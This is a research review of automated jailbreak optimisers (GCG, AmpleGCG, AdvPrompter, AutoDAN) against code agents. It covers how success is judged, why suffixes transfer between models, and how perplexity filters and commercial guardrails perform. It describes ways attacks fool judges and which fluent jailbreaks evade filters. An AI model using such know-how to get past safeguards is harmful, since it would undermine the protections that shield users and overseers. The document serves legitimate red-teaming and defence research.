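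One example does not show how often this occurred, and AutoDAN did not always have this effect. On RMCBench, it raised OpenCodeInterpreter's success rate from 18.68% to 32.42%. RMCBench's ordinary sentences may be easier to fit into a story than RedCode-Gen's function specifications, but the paper does not test this.

Agents may also react to text that looks like an attempt to persuade them. In the original RedCode study, Guo and colleagues put a short handwritten recommendation to run the code before the code itself, and some agents rejected the code more often than when they received it alone. The researchers concluded that these agents had become more cautious about requests that seemed designed to get around their safeguards.

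Some optimisers did much worse than others, and differences in how harmful their prompts looked do not explain why. Guo and colleagues had a language model rate the optimised prompts from 0 (harmless) to 5 (severe risk), and the averages ranged only from 2.80 for AdvPrompter to 2.96 for GCG. AutoDAN's prompts were rated slightly less harmful than GCG's but did much worse against OpenCodeInterpreter on RedCode-Exec.

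### Whether the pattern extends beyond these two agents

The paper's main purpose was to present the team's own attack system, which had higher success rates than all four optimisers on both agents. Researchers presenting their own method have little incentive to get the best possible results from competing ones. The team also ran the GCG search on a different model from the one it attacked, and mostly gave each optimiser a single try. The results may therefore understate what the optimisers could do under better conditions. The comparison with the no-attack baseline is less open to this concern, because the baseline needed no tuning and was tested in the same setting.

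Another limit is that the agents use models from 2024 or earlier. Developers have since changed their models and the software around them, so newer agents could be easier or harder to attack this way. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) reports that GCG, AmpleGCG and AutoDAN often fell below the no-attack baseline against newer models running in the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, because refusals increased.

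The optimisers' ranking is less likely to carry over. Against OpenCodeInterpreter, GCG had the highest success rate of the four on every test set, while AutoDAN had the lowest on two of the three. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreaks against agents, tested both on general AdvBench requests with an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B. AutoDAN succeeded with 76% of the requests and GCG with none. Both the model and the requests differ from those in the code-agent study, so either could explain the reversal. AutoDAN's fictional frame would be less out of place in a general request than in a request for a Python script.

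## What counts as a successful attack on a code agent

The two 2025 studies disagree partly because they count different things as successes. Tan and colleagues scored what the model wrote, using refusal keywords and GPT-4o, and did not run the code. Guo and colleagues used scripts to check what the code did on RedCode-Exec, but used GPT-4o to judge RedCode-Gen and keywords to judge RMCBench.

An invented example shows how these methods can differ. Suppose someone asks an agent to delete a protected file and gets one of four replies:

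| Agent's reply | Refusal keywords | Person or model reading the reply | Script checking for the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it will not help | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| Apologises for a slow start, then deletes the file | Refusal | Success | Success |
| Writes plausible code that looks for the file in the wrong place | Success | Probably success | Execution failure |
| Asks which file the user means | Success | Failure | Execution failure |

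### Refusal keywords

A keyword score is easy to compute and reproduce, but it counts a useless answer as a success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared nine automatic scores with human ratings of 1,361 replies to harmful requests, most of which had been altered by one of 17 jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching was too high by 0.48 on average, the largest error of the nine.

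It also ranked the jailbreaks badly. On GPT-3.5, its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to rate highly the jailbreaks that people rated low. Souly and colleagues found a possible reason when they ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training, so that refusals would not affect the results. The jailbreaks that did most to prevent refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse.

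The keyword rule from the original GCG paper did better in another test but still made many mistakes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared it with the majority verdict of three experts. The rule agreed with them about 80% of the time, but it wrongly counted as successful 23% of the attacks that the experts judged to have failed (its false positive rate).

The list of refusal phrases that Guo and colleagues used for RMCBench includes "not permitted" and "no permission". Operating systems use similar words when a program lacks the right to open a file, so an agent that wrote malicious code and mentioned such an error could count as having refused.

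### Model judges

A language model acting as judge can check whether a reply answers the request. The HarmBench judge, from 2024, is a version of Llama 2 trained to decide whether a reply is an example of the harmful behaviour requested. StrongREJECT, from the same year, asks a model whether the target refused and how specific and convincing the reply was. It then calculates

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

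where "refused" is 1 or 0 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal always scores zero. A reply rated 0.75 for being specific and 0.5 for being convincing scores 0.625. In the comparison by Souly and colleagues, both judges were too high by only about 0.01 on average. The result for HarmBench is the more convincing of the two, since the researchers were testing someone else's judge.

Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about how reliable these judges are. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two sets of replies. The first set contained 400 replies to GCG and four other attacks. On this set, StrongREJECT matched the human labels 89.5% of the time and HarmBench 88.3%. The best judge was JADES, at 92.3%, which splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answers separately.

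The second set had 330 replies, none of them outright refusals, and people had labelled only 73 as successes. The judge from JailbreakBench, which gives a single overall verdict, classified 85.5% of the replies correctly, compared with about 78% for a judge that called every reply a failure. More than a third of the replies that the JailbreakBench judge called successes were failures.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges often did little better than chance. One of its measures is the probability that a judge scores a harmful reply higher than a harmless one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. On replies from Llama-3.1-8B, the judge JailJudge reached 0.64 for GCG attacks but only 0.48 for a GCG variant that uses a judge's verdict to guide its search. That variant may therefore find prompts that fool judges instead of the target.

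The study used more than 6,600 human labels, but only for replies that a version of StrongREJECT had already marked as harmful. This removed the obvious refusals, which are easy to judge, and kept the replies that StrongREJECT had wrongly marked as harmful, which other judges may also get wrong. The poor results therefore don't apply to all replies, but they still matter because an attack success rate counts only replies that a judge has marked as harmful.

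A judge can also distort a comparison if it makes more mistakes on one side than on the other. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ its false positive rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that the expected attack success rate is

$$E(\text{ASR}) = t\,\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

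In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. The same could happen when comparing optimised requests with plain ones. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that unreadable suffixes may produce confused replies that judges mistake for successes. GCG could then appear to help even if it doesn't.

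False positives matter more when an attack is repeated. On Mu's first set, JADES had a false positive rate of 5.8%. If its mistakes were independent, ten failed attempts at the same request would have a 45% chance of producing at least one apparent success. Real successes also accumulate with repetition, even without an optimiser. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama-2-7B 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once, although some were barely harmful. An optimiser given three tries therefore needs to be compared with a baseline given three tries.

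### Judging code by reading it

Code is harder to judge because a program can look harmful and complete but not work. Some judges are designed to ignore this. *AttnGCG* (2024) uses a GPT-4 judge with instructions from a 2023 competition that allow errors in the code as long as the reply contains actual code and not just comments.

Human reviewers working for Guo and colleagues rechecked the RedCode-Gen results that GPT-4o had judged successful and agreed with 90.5% of them. GPT-4o's common mistakes were accepting unfinished fragments and outlines without a real implementation. The scale GPT-4o used counts incomplete code as a success, so the reviewers seem to have applied a somewhat stricter rule.

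An error rate of 9.5% would not change the main RedCode-Gen result for GCG. GCG succeeded 57 times against OpenCodeInterpreter, compared with 15 times for plain requests. Removing 9.5% of GCG's successes leaves about 52, and more than 70% of the 57 would have to be wrong for the gain to disappear. But Guo and colleagues do not give agreement rates for each optimiser, and the check covered only successes, so it can't measure how much harmful code GPT-4o missed.

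This kind of scoring also records few failures, meaning requests that end in neither refusal nor success. On RedCode-Gen, fewer than 4% of requests failed on either agent, whether they were plain or came from one of the four optimisers. On RedCode-Exec, where scripts checked the effect, between 26% and 43% failed. The tasks also differ, so the scoring method may not explain the whole gap.

### Human review

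Researchers usually test automatic scores against human labels, but the people labelling can disagree. Three people labelled each reply in Mu's first set, and their agreement was 0.823 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Mu points out that some of the automatic judges' apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in the labels.

The instructions given to labellers also affect what counts as a successful attack. Labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* had to decide whether the model was trying to comply, so malicious code could count as harmful even if it would not run. Under that rule, a human label and an execution check can give different results for the same program without either being wrong.

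Human review is also expensive. Souly and colleagues spent their whole labelling budget of $2,500 on their 1,361 replies. Studies of code agents have therefore used small samples. Saha and colleagues checked 100 outputs by hand and found only three where the human and model verdicts on harm differed. In each of these, one of the two verdicts was "unclear". The agreement is encouraging, but Saha and colleagues did the labelling themselves.

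### Checking what the code did

In the original *RedCode* paper, Guo and colleagues argue against relying on model judges because such judges make errors and an agent's record may lack the information needed to identify the harm. The published script for scoring the file-deletion test counts the attack as a success if the file is gone from the sandbox, whatever the agent said. If the file is still there, the script searches the agent's reply for refusal phrases. It counts a reply with such a phrase as a refusal and any other reply as an execution failure.

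These scripts provide the most direct evidence of harm, but each checks for only one effect. If an agent deleted the wrong file, the attack would count as a failure even though it had done damage. Scripts that search the agent's output also have some of the weaknesses of keyword scoring. When the task is to read a system file, for example, the script looks for a word from the file, so an agent that invented plausible contents could pass, while one that read the file but only summarised it could fail.

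Saha and colleagues use a more general check, in which a second agent reports whether the program ran without errors. They found no mistakes in 50 cases checked by hand. However, a program can run without errors and still not do what the attacker wanted.

Whether code runs also depends on the kind of program. In the tests, agents produced harmful code for 61% of adware requests and 64% of rootkit requests, but the adware ran without errors in 56% of cases and the rootkits in only 27%. Rootkits often depend on low-level features of a particular operating system, so some may have failed because of the sandbox rather than the agent.

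### Where the attacks on OpenCodeInterpreter failed

RedCode-Exec classes each result as a refusal, an execution failure or a success, which shows how each optimiser's attacks failed. The table gives the share of OpenCodeInterpreter's 810 requests that ended in each outcome. The execution failure rate is 100% minus the refusal and success rates, and the last column gives the success rate among requests the agent did not refuse.

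| Method | Refused | Execution failure | Success | Success if not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 14.70 | 29.84 | 55.46 | 65.0 |
| GCG | 12.84 | 32.47 | 54.69 | 62.7 |
| AmpleGCG | 32.59 | 26.30 | 41.11 | 61.0 |
| AdvPrompter | 14.57 | 39.01 | 46.42 | 54.3 |
| AutoDAN | 27.65 | 43.09 | 29.26 | 40.4 |

AdvPrompter left the refusal rate almost unchanged, but about 74 more requests ended in execution failure. With AmpleGCG, the refusal rate more than doubled and execution failures fell slightly. If AmpleGCG's requests that were not refused had succeeded as often as plain requests that were not refused, its success rate would have been 43.8%, so added refusals account for most of the fall from 55.46% to 41.11%.

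AutoDAN suffered from both problems, with refusals and execution failures each rising by about 13 percentage points. The last column needs careful reading because the agent did not refuse the same requests under every method. AutoDAN may have provoked refusals on easy tasks and left the harder ones, though this is unlikely to explain the whole drop from 65.0% to 40.4%. Even if the agent had still refused everything it refused before, and every added refusal had fallen on a request that would otherwise have succeeded, about 344 requests would have succeeded, compared with the 237 that did.

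The table can't show why the execution failures occurred, because the category includes code with bugs, code that does something else, requests for clarification and refusals in words that the script does not recognise. AdvPrompter's extra failures could mean that its suffixes made the agent write worse code or changed how it interpreted the task. The refusal column is also mixed, and includes a response to AutoDAN in which OpenCodeInterpreter described the request as outside its expertise.

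Retries can also change how many unsuccessful attacks count as refusals and how many as execution failures. When Guo and colleagues gave AutoDAN up to three tries per request, the agent's refusal rate nearly doubled to 53.70%, even though AutoDAN's success rate also rose. Execution failures fell from 43.09% to 7.04%. Many requests must have moved from failure to refusal, perhaps because the agent refused a later version of a request it had first tried to carry out. The other three methods had fewer refusals with retries.

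The pattern was also weaker on ReAct, the other agent. Among the requests that ReAct did not refuse, success fell from 63.9% without an attack to 60.0% with AdvPrompter and 59.8% with AutoDAN, but rose to 67.9% with GCG and 68.7% with AmpleGCG. Optimised text therefore does not always make an agent worse at completing the task.

### When the scores point in different directions

A keyword score measures the share of requests that the agent does not refuse. If $r$ is the refusal rate and $q$ is the success rate among the remaining requests, then

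$$\text{keyword score} = 1 - r \qquad \text{execution success} = (1-r)\,q$$

An optimiser that lowers $r$ always raises the keyword score, but it raises execution success only if $q$ does not fall too far. On RedCode-Exec, GCG's keyword score would have been 87.2%, compared with 85.3% for plain requests, but its execution success, as measured by the scripts, was 0.8 points lower. To match the plain requests, GCG needed 63.6% of the unrefused requests to succeed, and 62.7% did. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. AdvPrompter's keyword score would have been the same as for plain requests, but its execution success was nine points lower, which is too large a difference to be due to chance.

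The gains on RMCBench could therefore be smaller than they look. GCG raised the keyword score from 18.68% to 43.96%, or about 25 points. If unrefused requests had produced working code as often as unrefused requests succeeded on RedCode-Exec, the gain would have been about 15 points. The tasks are different, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests an execution check would reduce GCG's advantage without removing it.

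A low execution score can also mean that an agent complied but wrote code that failed, so it doesn't by itself show that the agent resisted the attack or that the optimiser failed to overcome refusal. OpenCodeInterpreter had only three rounds of interaction to complete each task, and it might have corrected some of its failed code with more rounds or a better underlying model.

In tests by Saha and colleagues, GPT-4.1 complied with nearly every request when the workspace contained a single unfinished malicious file, but only 7% of requests led to a harmful program that ran without errors. With a larger unfinished project, it complied about as often, and 44% of requests led to such a program. In about half of all single-file runs across the models tested, the agent's editing tool failed at least once to find where the missing code belonged, so the low single-file figure does not mean that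 the agent was safer there.

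## Whether the shortfall comes from code or from changing models

The two 2025 studies also differ in where they got their attack text. Tan and colleagues ran GCG on the same models they attacked. Guo and colleagues took their GCG and AmpleGCG suffixes from other models and normally sent the agent one suffix per request. Because transfer is less reliable than a direct attack, some of Guo and colleagues' poor results could come from the change of model rather than from code.

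### The source models in the code-agent study

For GCG, Guo and colleagues ran the search on DeepSeek-Coder and kept the suffix with the lowest loss. OpenCodeInterpreter's model is based on DeepSeek-Coder, so the source and target were closely related. The search was much shorter than the one in the original GCG paper, which may also have weakened the results.

The change of model was larger for AmpleGCG. The team used AmpleGCG-Plus, which was trained on suffixes that worked on Llama-2, a chat model from a different company. They kept only the first suffix it produced for each request.

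It is harder to tell whether the other two methods involved transfer between models. The paper's description suggests that the team trained AdvPrompter against the target, which would mean no transfer, but the wording is ambiguous. The paper does not name a source model for AutoDAN. It also does not name the model behind ReAct, the second agent, so it is unclear how closely any of the source models resembled ReAct's model.

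### How well attacks transferred in 2023 and 2024

The table gives the success rates, in per cent, that Zou and colleagues recorded on commercial chatbots in 2023 with 388 general requests. The suffix in the second row came from a search on four Vicuna and Guanaco models at once. In the last row, a request counts as a success if any of several suffixes worked.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
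|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One GCG suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Best of several | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

Zou and colleagues suggest that the attack worked so well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies. They also saw signs that the search could overfit its source models. In one run, success on the closed models rose during the first half of the search and then started to fall, while the loss on the source models levelled off. The suffix with the lowest loss therefore does not always transfer best.

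Liao and Sun tested three of the methods between open models, using 100 AdvBench requests. Their success rates, in per cent, depended heavily on the pair of models:

| Method | Source model | Attempts per request | Vicuna | Llama-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Llama-2 | 1 | 3 | – | 34 |
| GCG | Llama-2 | 257 | 19 | – | 93 |
| GCG | Vicuna | 1 | – | 0 | 10 |
| GCG | Vicuna | 88 | – | 0 | 68 |
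| AutoDAN | Llama-2 | 1 | 32 | – | 83 |
| AutoDAN | Vicuna | 1 | – | 2 | 93 |
| AmpleGCG | Llama-2 | 100 | 57 | – | 87 |
| AmpleGCG | Vicuna | 100 | – | 0 | 92 |

Attacks optimised on Vicuna worked on at most 2% of requests when sent to Llama-2. Liao and Sun note that the two models share a foundation and think the difference comes from later training. Llama-2 went through repeated rounds of safety testing and reinforcement learning, while Vicuna was mainly trained to imitate ChatGPT. GCG suffixes may therefore fail to transfer from DeepSeek-Coder to OpenCodeInterpreter, even though those models also share a foundation.

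Mistral was vulnerable to almost everything, but the comparison didn't test the requests without an attack, so some of them might have succeeded anyway. The AutoDAN result from Llama-2 to Vicuna was 32%, less than half the 72.9% that AutoDAN's own paper reported for the same pair.

Results on closed models were equally uneven. AutoDAN's prompts succeeded on at most 4% of 50 requests against two versions of GPT-3.5, and on none against GPT-4. A version of AmpleGCG trained on four open models reached 74% and 92% on the two versions of GPT-3.5, but only 6% on GPT-4, even with 200 suffixes per request. Kumar and colleagues later measured success rates on GPT-4o of 18% for AmpleGCG-Plus, also with 200 suffixes, and 4% for AdvPrompter.

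All of these target models are several generations old. Newer optimisers have overtaken all four methods, so these figures are not an upper limit on what automated attacks can achieve.

### One attempt and many attempts

For several of these rates, a request counts as broken if any one of many attempts worked, so those rates can't be compared with the rate for a single attempt.

Suppose that each suffix from a generator has a 10% chance of working on any request, independently of the others. With one suffix per request, the success rate is 10%. With ten it is 65%, and with 50 it is

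$$1-(1-0.1)^{50} \approx 99.5\%$$

If each of a generator's suffixes has an independent 10% chance of working, 50 attempts per request will succeed on about 99.5% of requests. A second method whose suffixes work 40% of the time is four times as good per attempt, but its reported 40% looks poor beside 99.5%. Converting one kind of rate into the other requires knowing how the successes are spread across requests. If the generator's suffixes always worked on the same 10% of requests and never on the rest, 50 attempts would still give 10%.

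Real results fall between these extremes. When Liao and Sun tried 50 AmpleGCG suffixes per request on Llama-2, roughly 7% of the suffixes worked. Independent attempts at that rate would have broken about 98% of the requests, but the suffixes broke 83%, presumably because the successes were concentrated on the easier requests.

In tests by Kumar and colleagues, only about 7% of AmpleGCG-Plus suffixes worked even on Llama-2, the generator's source model. Guo and colleagues sent one such suffix to an agent built on a different model. The generator's first suffix may be better than average, but it still had little chance of overcoming a refusal. Its gain of ten percentage points against OpenCodeInterpreter on RedCode-Gen is about as much as could be expected from one suffix.

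Tan and colleagues averaged their ten runs, so their rates are also for a single attempt. The number of attempts therefore helps explain why AmpleGCG did so much worse on code agents than in its original tests, but not why the two 2025 studies disagree.

Guo and colleagues also pooled attempts made with different methods. On RedCode-Exec, OpenCodeInterpreter carried out 55.19% of the plain requests in this experiment. The figure rose to 62.47% when a request counted as a success if either the plain version or GCG's version worked. Including the other three methods raised it to 68.64%.

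Making five attempts per request gained about 13 percentage points, even though no single method beat the plain requests. The experiment has no control that sends the agent each plain request five times. Such repetition might have helped less than usual, because the team set the agent to give its most probable reply nearly every time. Five harmless rewordings of each request would be a better control, since they would show how much of the gain comes from simply varying the text.

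### Why some attacks transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested suffixes on 13 open models and found that they transferred inconsistently. Models trained on people's preferences between replies were extremely hard to jailbreak, even when the search ran directly on them. Suffixes easily jailbroke models that had only learned to imitate sample replies, although these models refused many unsafe requests without a suffix.

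If a suffix fails on a new model, that model may therefore also be one that would have resisted a direct attack. The result does not always hold, though, since Zou and colleagues reported an 84% attack success rate on Llama-2, which had preference training.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause inside the models. They used GCG to make 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models, 100 for every request in a set of 100, and tried each suffix on the other requests. They then measured how much the suffix weakened the internal pattern that accompanies refusal:

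$$\text{push} = \langle a_{\text{plain}}, v \rangle - \langle a_{\text{suffix}}, v \rangle$$

Here $v$ is the refusal pattern, and $a_{\text{plain}}$ and $a_{\text{suffix}}$ are the model's activations for the request without and with the suffix. Each bracket measures how strongly the pattern is present. If its value is 10 for the plain request and 4 with the suffix, the push is 6.

Suffixes with a larger push were more likely to work on new requests in all four models. The same measure helped predict which suffixes made on Llama 3.2 would work on Qwen. Too few suffixes made on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2 for the analysis to find a significant pattern. As with Vicuna and Llama-2, text fitted to the more resistant model transferred better to the less resistant one than the other way round.

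Similarity in meaning between the old request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in success. This is evidence against the idea that a suffix stops working just because the subject changes, for example from fraud to malware. But the requests all came from one chat benchmark, and a reply could count as successful without including working code.

Similarity between models seems to matter more. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, gave 20 open models the same 10,329 jailbreak prompts and collected ten replies to each. They define a jailbreak's strength as the average score of the ten replies and its success as the highest score. If nine replies score 0 and one scores 0.9, the strength is 0.09 and the success is 0.9.

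They measured how alike two models were by checking whether both represented the same harmless prompts as similar to each other. The more alike the models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Transfer was also strong between some dissimilar models, but it was never weak between highly similar ones.

A more recent paper, *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026), limits this finding. It measured how often GCG suffixes transferred between models. Within a family, such as the Llama models, the correlation between model similarity and transfer was 0.91. Between families it was −0.34, so more similar models had slightly less transfer. The results may conflict partly because the two papers measure different things. Angell and colleagues asked how well results on one model predict results on another, and such predictions can be good even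 when few attacks succeed.

Wertheizer and colleagues also found that the success rate of transferred attacks depends on the requests. Suffixes from other models worked on Mistral-7B for 36% of AdvBench requests, but attacks transferred from a smaller group of models worked for only 11.8% of HarmBench requests.

The correlation within families suggests that conditions were fairly good for transferring GCG's suffixes to OpenCodeInterpreter, since the source model was closely related. AmpleGCG's suffixes came from a different model family and did worse than GCG's on every test set. Weak transfer would produce this order, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

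### GCG on an agent without a change of model

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, June 2026) shows how GCG performs on an agent when the search runs on the agent's own model. The study used GCG for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. The agents worked with email, bank accounts, travel bookings and team chat. An attack counted as a success only if a check of the environment showed that the agent had taken the attacker's action, such as sending a particular message.

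With direct access to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, GCG succeeded in 24.1% of cases. An automated method that uses no gradients and rewrites its text after seeing the agent's responses succeeded in 45.2%. Changing models cannot explain GCG's low rate here. The difficulty of making the model take an exact action cannot fully explain it either, because the other method did this nearly twice as often with the same model. Hofer and colleagues attribute the gap to GCG's search, which was unstable with a reasonable amount of computing time.

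Attacks optimised on the small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. Prompt injection differs from the requests in the code-agent study because the hidden instruction may be something the agent would do if its user asked. Still, the experiment suggests that some of GCG's weakness on code agents comes from GCG itself.

### Separating the two explanations

Weak transfer can explain why an optimiser fails to raise success, but not why it lowers success below the no-attack baseline. If a suffix has no effect on the new model, the agent should do about as well as it does with the plain request. For success to fall below that level, the added text must either provoke refusals or make the agent fail at the task.

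OpenCodeInterpreter's refusals are informative because the source models differ so much. The table compares these refusals with refusals of plain requests on RedCode-Exec and on the 30 SQL injection requests.

| Method | Source model | Refused, RedCode-Exec (%) | Refused, SQL injection (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 14.70 | 2 |
| GCG | Close relative of the target | 12.84 | 0 |
| AdvPrompter | Apparently the target | 14.57 | 1 |
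| AmpleGCG | Llama-2 | 32.59 | 24 |
| AutoDAN | Not named | 27.65 | 28 |

AmpleGCG, which was fitted to an unrelated model, provoked many extra refusals, while the two methods that seem to have been fitted to the target or a close relative provoked none. This makes sense because a search on the target would tend to discard text that made refusal more likely there, and a search on another model can't detect this effect. Changing models can therefore contribute to the shortfall if the text also contains something that makes the new model more likely to refuse.

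The pattern does not always hold, since AutoDAN made the same agent refuse less often on RMCBench. The methods also produce very different kinds of text, and AutoDAN's fictional framing might have made a programming agent less likely to comply whichever model it was optimised on.

GCG and AdvPrompter did worse in the SQL test, although they caused no extra refusals. Weak transfer is a poor explanation, since there were hardly any refusals to overcome. The agent must have written scripts that did not work or did not contain the flaw.

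A rough calculation for RedCode-Exec separates the two effects. Suppose perfect transfer had removed every refusal, and the newly accepted requests had succeeded as often as those already accepted with the same method. GCG's success rate would then have been about 63% and AmpleGCG's 61%, both above the 55.46% for plain requests. AdvPrompter would have reached 54% and AutoDAN 40%. Better transfer could therefore have turned AmpleGCG's large loss into a modest gain, but AutoDAN would have stayed far below the rate for plain requests because so many of its accepted requests ended in execution failure.

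Extra text can also interfere with general requests. When Zou and colleagues joined three suffixes into one, the success rate on GPT-4 fell from 29.1% with a single suffix to 24.2%. GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the input and responded with a request for clarification. Such failures probably reduce an attack's success more against code agents, which have to produce a working program.

All four optimisers made ReAct refuse more often on RMCBench, so broken code cannot explain the losses there. Without knowing which model ReAct used, we cannot tell whether suffixes fitted to it would have avoided the extra refusals. Guo and colleagues did not report a control with random text of the same length, which would at least have shown whether the agent was reacting to the optimised wording or to any strange addition.

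## Whether defences built for chat requests protect code agents

Many developers train a model to refuse harmful requests and also add defences around it. Some of these defences check each request for signs of an attack, and most of those were designed for chat. They work well against unreadable suffixes, but they can mistake ordinary code for an attack. They also do little to protect an agent that already carries out most harmful requests when they are stated plainly. Sandboxes and other limits on an agent's actions can help even when nobody recognises the attack, although there is less evidence on how well they work.

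### How perplexity filters work

A perplexity filter flags text that a language model finds too improbable, which includes most GCG suffixes.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested two versions of a perplexity filter. The basic version lets a prompt through if its log perplexity, averaged over all its tokens, is below a threshold the developer chooses. The second splits the prompt into short windows and flags it if any window's log perplexity exceeds the threshold.

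Measuring perplexity in windows can reveal a suffix that the average over the whole prompt hides. Suppose a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens with an average of 3 on this logarithmic scale, which is a perplexity of about 20, and a 20-token suffix with an average of 7, or about 1,100. The average for the whole prompt is 3.4, a perplexity of only 30, but the windows that cover the suffix score much higher. This could matter for code agents, since their prompts may include whole files.

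Jain and colleagues set each perplexity filter's threshold at the highest value among AdvBench's plain requests, so the filters let every plain harmful request through and left the model to refuse it. In tests with five open chat models, the filters caught all the GCG prompts except for 1% on one model with the basic filter. The researchers then changed GCG to also lower the perplexity of its suffixes. It had difficulty doing this while still jailbreaking the models, and its success rate fell below that of plain harmful requests.

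On average, the basic filter also wrongly flagged 6.3% of a set of everyday instructions and the windowed filter 8.9%, with a range of 2.5% to 16.2% across the five models. Jain and colleagues considered this too many false alarms to refuse every flagged prompt outright. They suggested sending flagged prompts to further checks or using the flags to help identify malicious users.

Later results for unreadable text are less consistent. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a windowed filter against an optimiser that, like GCG, produces nonsense. With Gemini 1.5, the filter caught 81% of the attack texts without flagging any harmless emails. But with Gemini 2.0, the same kind of attack succeeded 97.8% of the time despite a perplexity filter. According to the paper, results for defences on one version of Gemini often do not hold for the next.

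### Why readable prompts get through

Perplexity filters don't detect readable jailbreaks, which is why AutoDAN's success rates did not change when its developers added the filter. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) reports the same result for handwritten jailbreaks. Its classifier, trained on each prompt's perplexity and length, caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test set but none of the 23 handwritten jailbreaks.

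Perplexity filtering still misses fluent jailbreaks on more recent models. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on 3,000 records of fluent prompts, and it flagged none of the 346 successful jailbreaks at any of five thresholds. The paper attributes this to using the filter against the wrong kind of attack, since it still works on the kind it was built to detect.

A defence can also look for the opposite pattern, since many handwritten jailbreaks are long and very fluent. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for a set of open-source safety tools, describes a check that divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high values. At the default setting, it caught 31.19% of a mixed collection of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7.44% of the other prompts. It seems a poor fit for code agents, because long, clear instructions are also common in ordinary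 programming work.

### Whether code sets off false alarms

Code is full of brackets, abbreviations and invented names, so a model trained on prose may assign it a low probability. Several developers and researchers expect this to cause false alarms in perplexity filters. NVIDIA warns that both of its perplexity checks will produce "significantly more false positives" on code. Google's paper warns of a similar problem with code, web addresses and mathematics, and says that a single threshold may not suit every topic.

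Alon and Kamfonas looked at about 175,000 harmless prompts, including 10,000 about Python code. Nearly 90% of their GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, but some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the GCG prompts. Many of the highest scores came from very short prompts, particularly those with code, mathematical expressions, misspellings or words from other languages. Adding prompt length as an input to their classifier helped because GCG prompts are always fairly long. Prompt length may help less with code agents, since programmers can paste in long pieces of code.

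None of these three sources gives a false alarm rate for code, and other measurements are only indirect. *The Perplexity Paradox* (2026) measured the perplexity of 723 tokens from coding and reasoning prompts. Python syntax had a mean of 928,636, or 79 times that of ordinary content words. The sample is small, and a few extreme tokens can dominate a mean. They affect a perplexity filter much less because it averages logarithms, so the figure does not mean that a filter would flag most Python.

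*The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) measured perplexity with 18 models and found that it varied by programming language. A threshold that suits one language could therefore cause too many false alarms in another. The choice of model also matters, and NVIDIA's checks and those of Alon and Kamfonas use versions of GPT-2, which was trained mainly on web pages. A model trained on more code would probably assign ordinary programs lower perplexity, and might separate them from GCG suffixes better.

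Even a small rise in false alarms has a large effect when attacks are rare. If a share $\pi$ of prompts are attacks, and a filter flags a share $d$ of the attacks and a share $f$ of the harmless prompts, then the share of flagged prompts that are really attacks is

$$\frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

NVIDIA's check for unreadable text caught 49 of 50 GCG-style prompts and wrongly flagged 0.04% of harmless English prompts. At those rates, if one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, about 71% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks. If code raised the false alarm rate to 5%, a figure assumed here for illustration, only about 2% would be. The check may catch a smaller share of other attacks, because NVIDIA set its threshold using the same 50 prompts.

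The clearest measurements of false alarms on code come from tests of commercial filters for harmful content and jailbreaks. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* describes tests that the security company Palo Alto Networks ran on three unnamed cloud platforms before March 2025. Using the strictest settings, the researchers sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks to each platform's input filter.

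| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | Of these, code reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 112 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 114 | 131 | 25 |

On Platforms 1 and 2, every false alarm was a request to review code. Unit 42 suggests that filters may mistake certain keywords or formats in code for an exploit. Platform 3 also blocked code reviews, but it blocked even more mathematics questions (95). If the harmless prompts were drawn equally from their four source collections, Platform 3 blocked 10% of the code reviews, while Platform 2 blocked 2.4% and stopped almost as many jailbreaks. Code therefore causes false alarms, but a well-tuned filter can keep them fairly rare.

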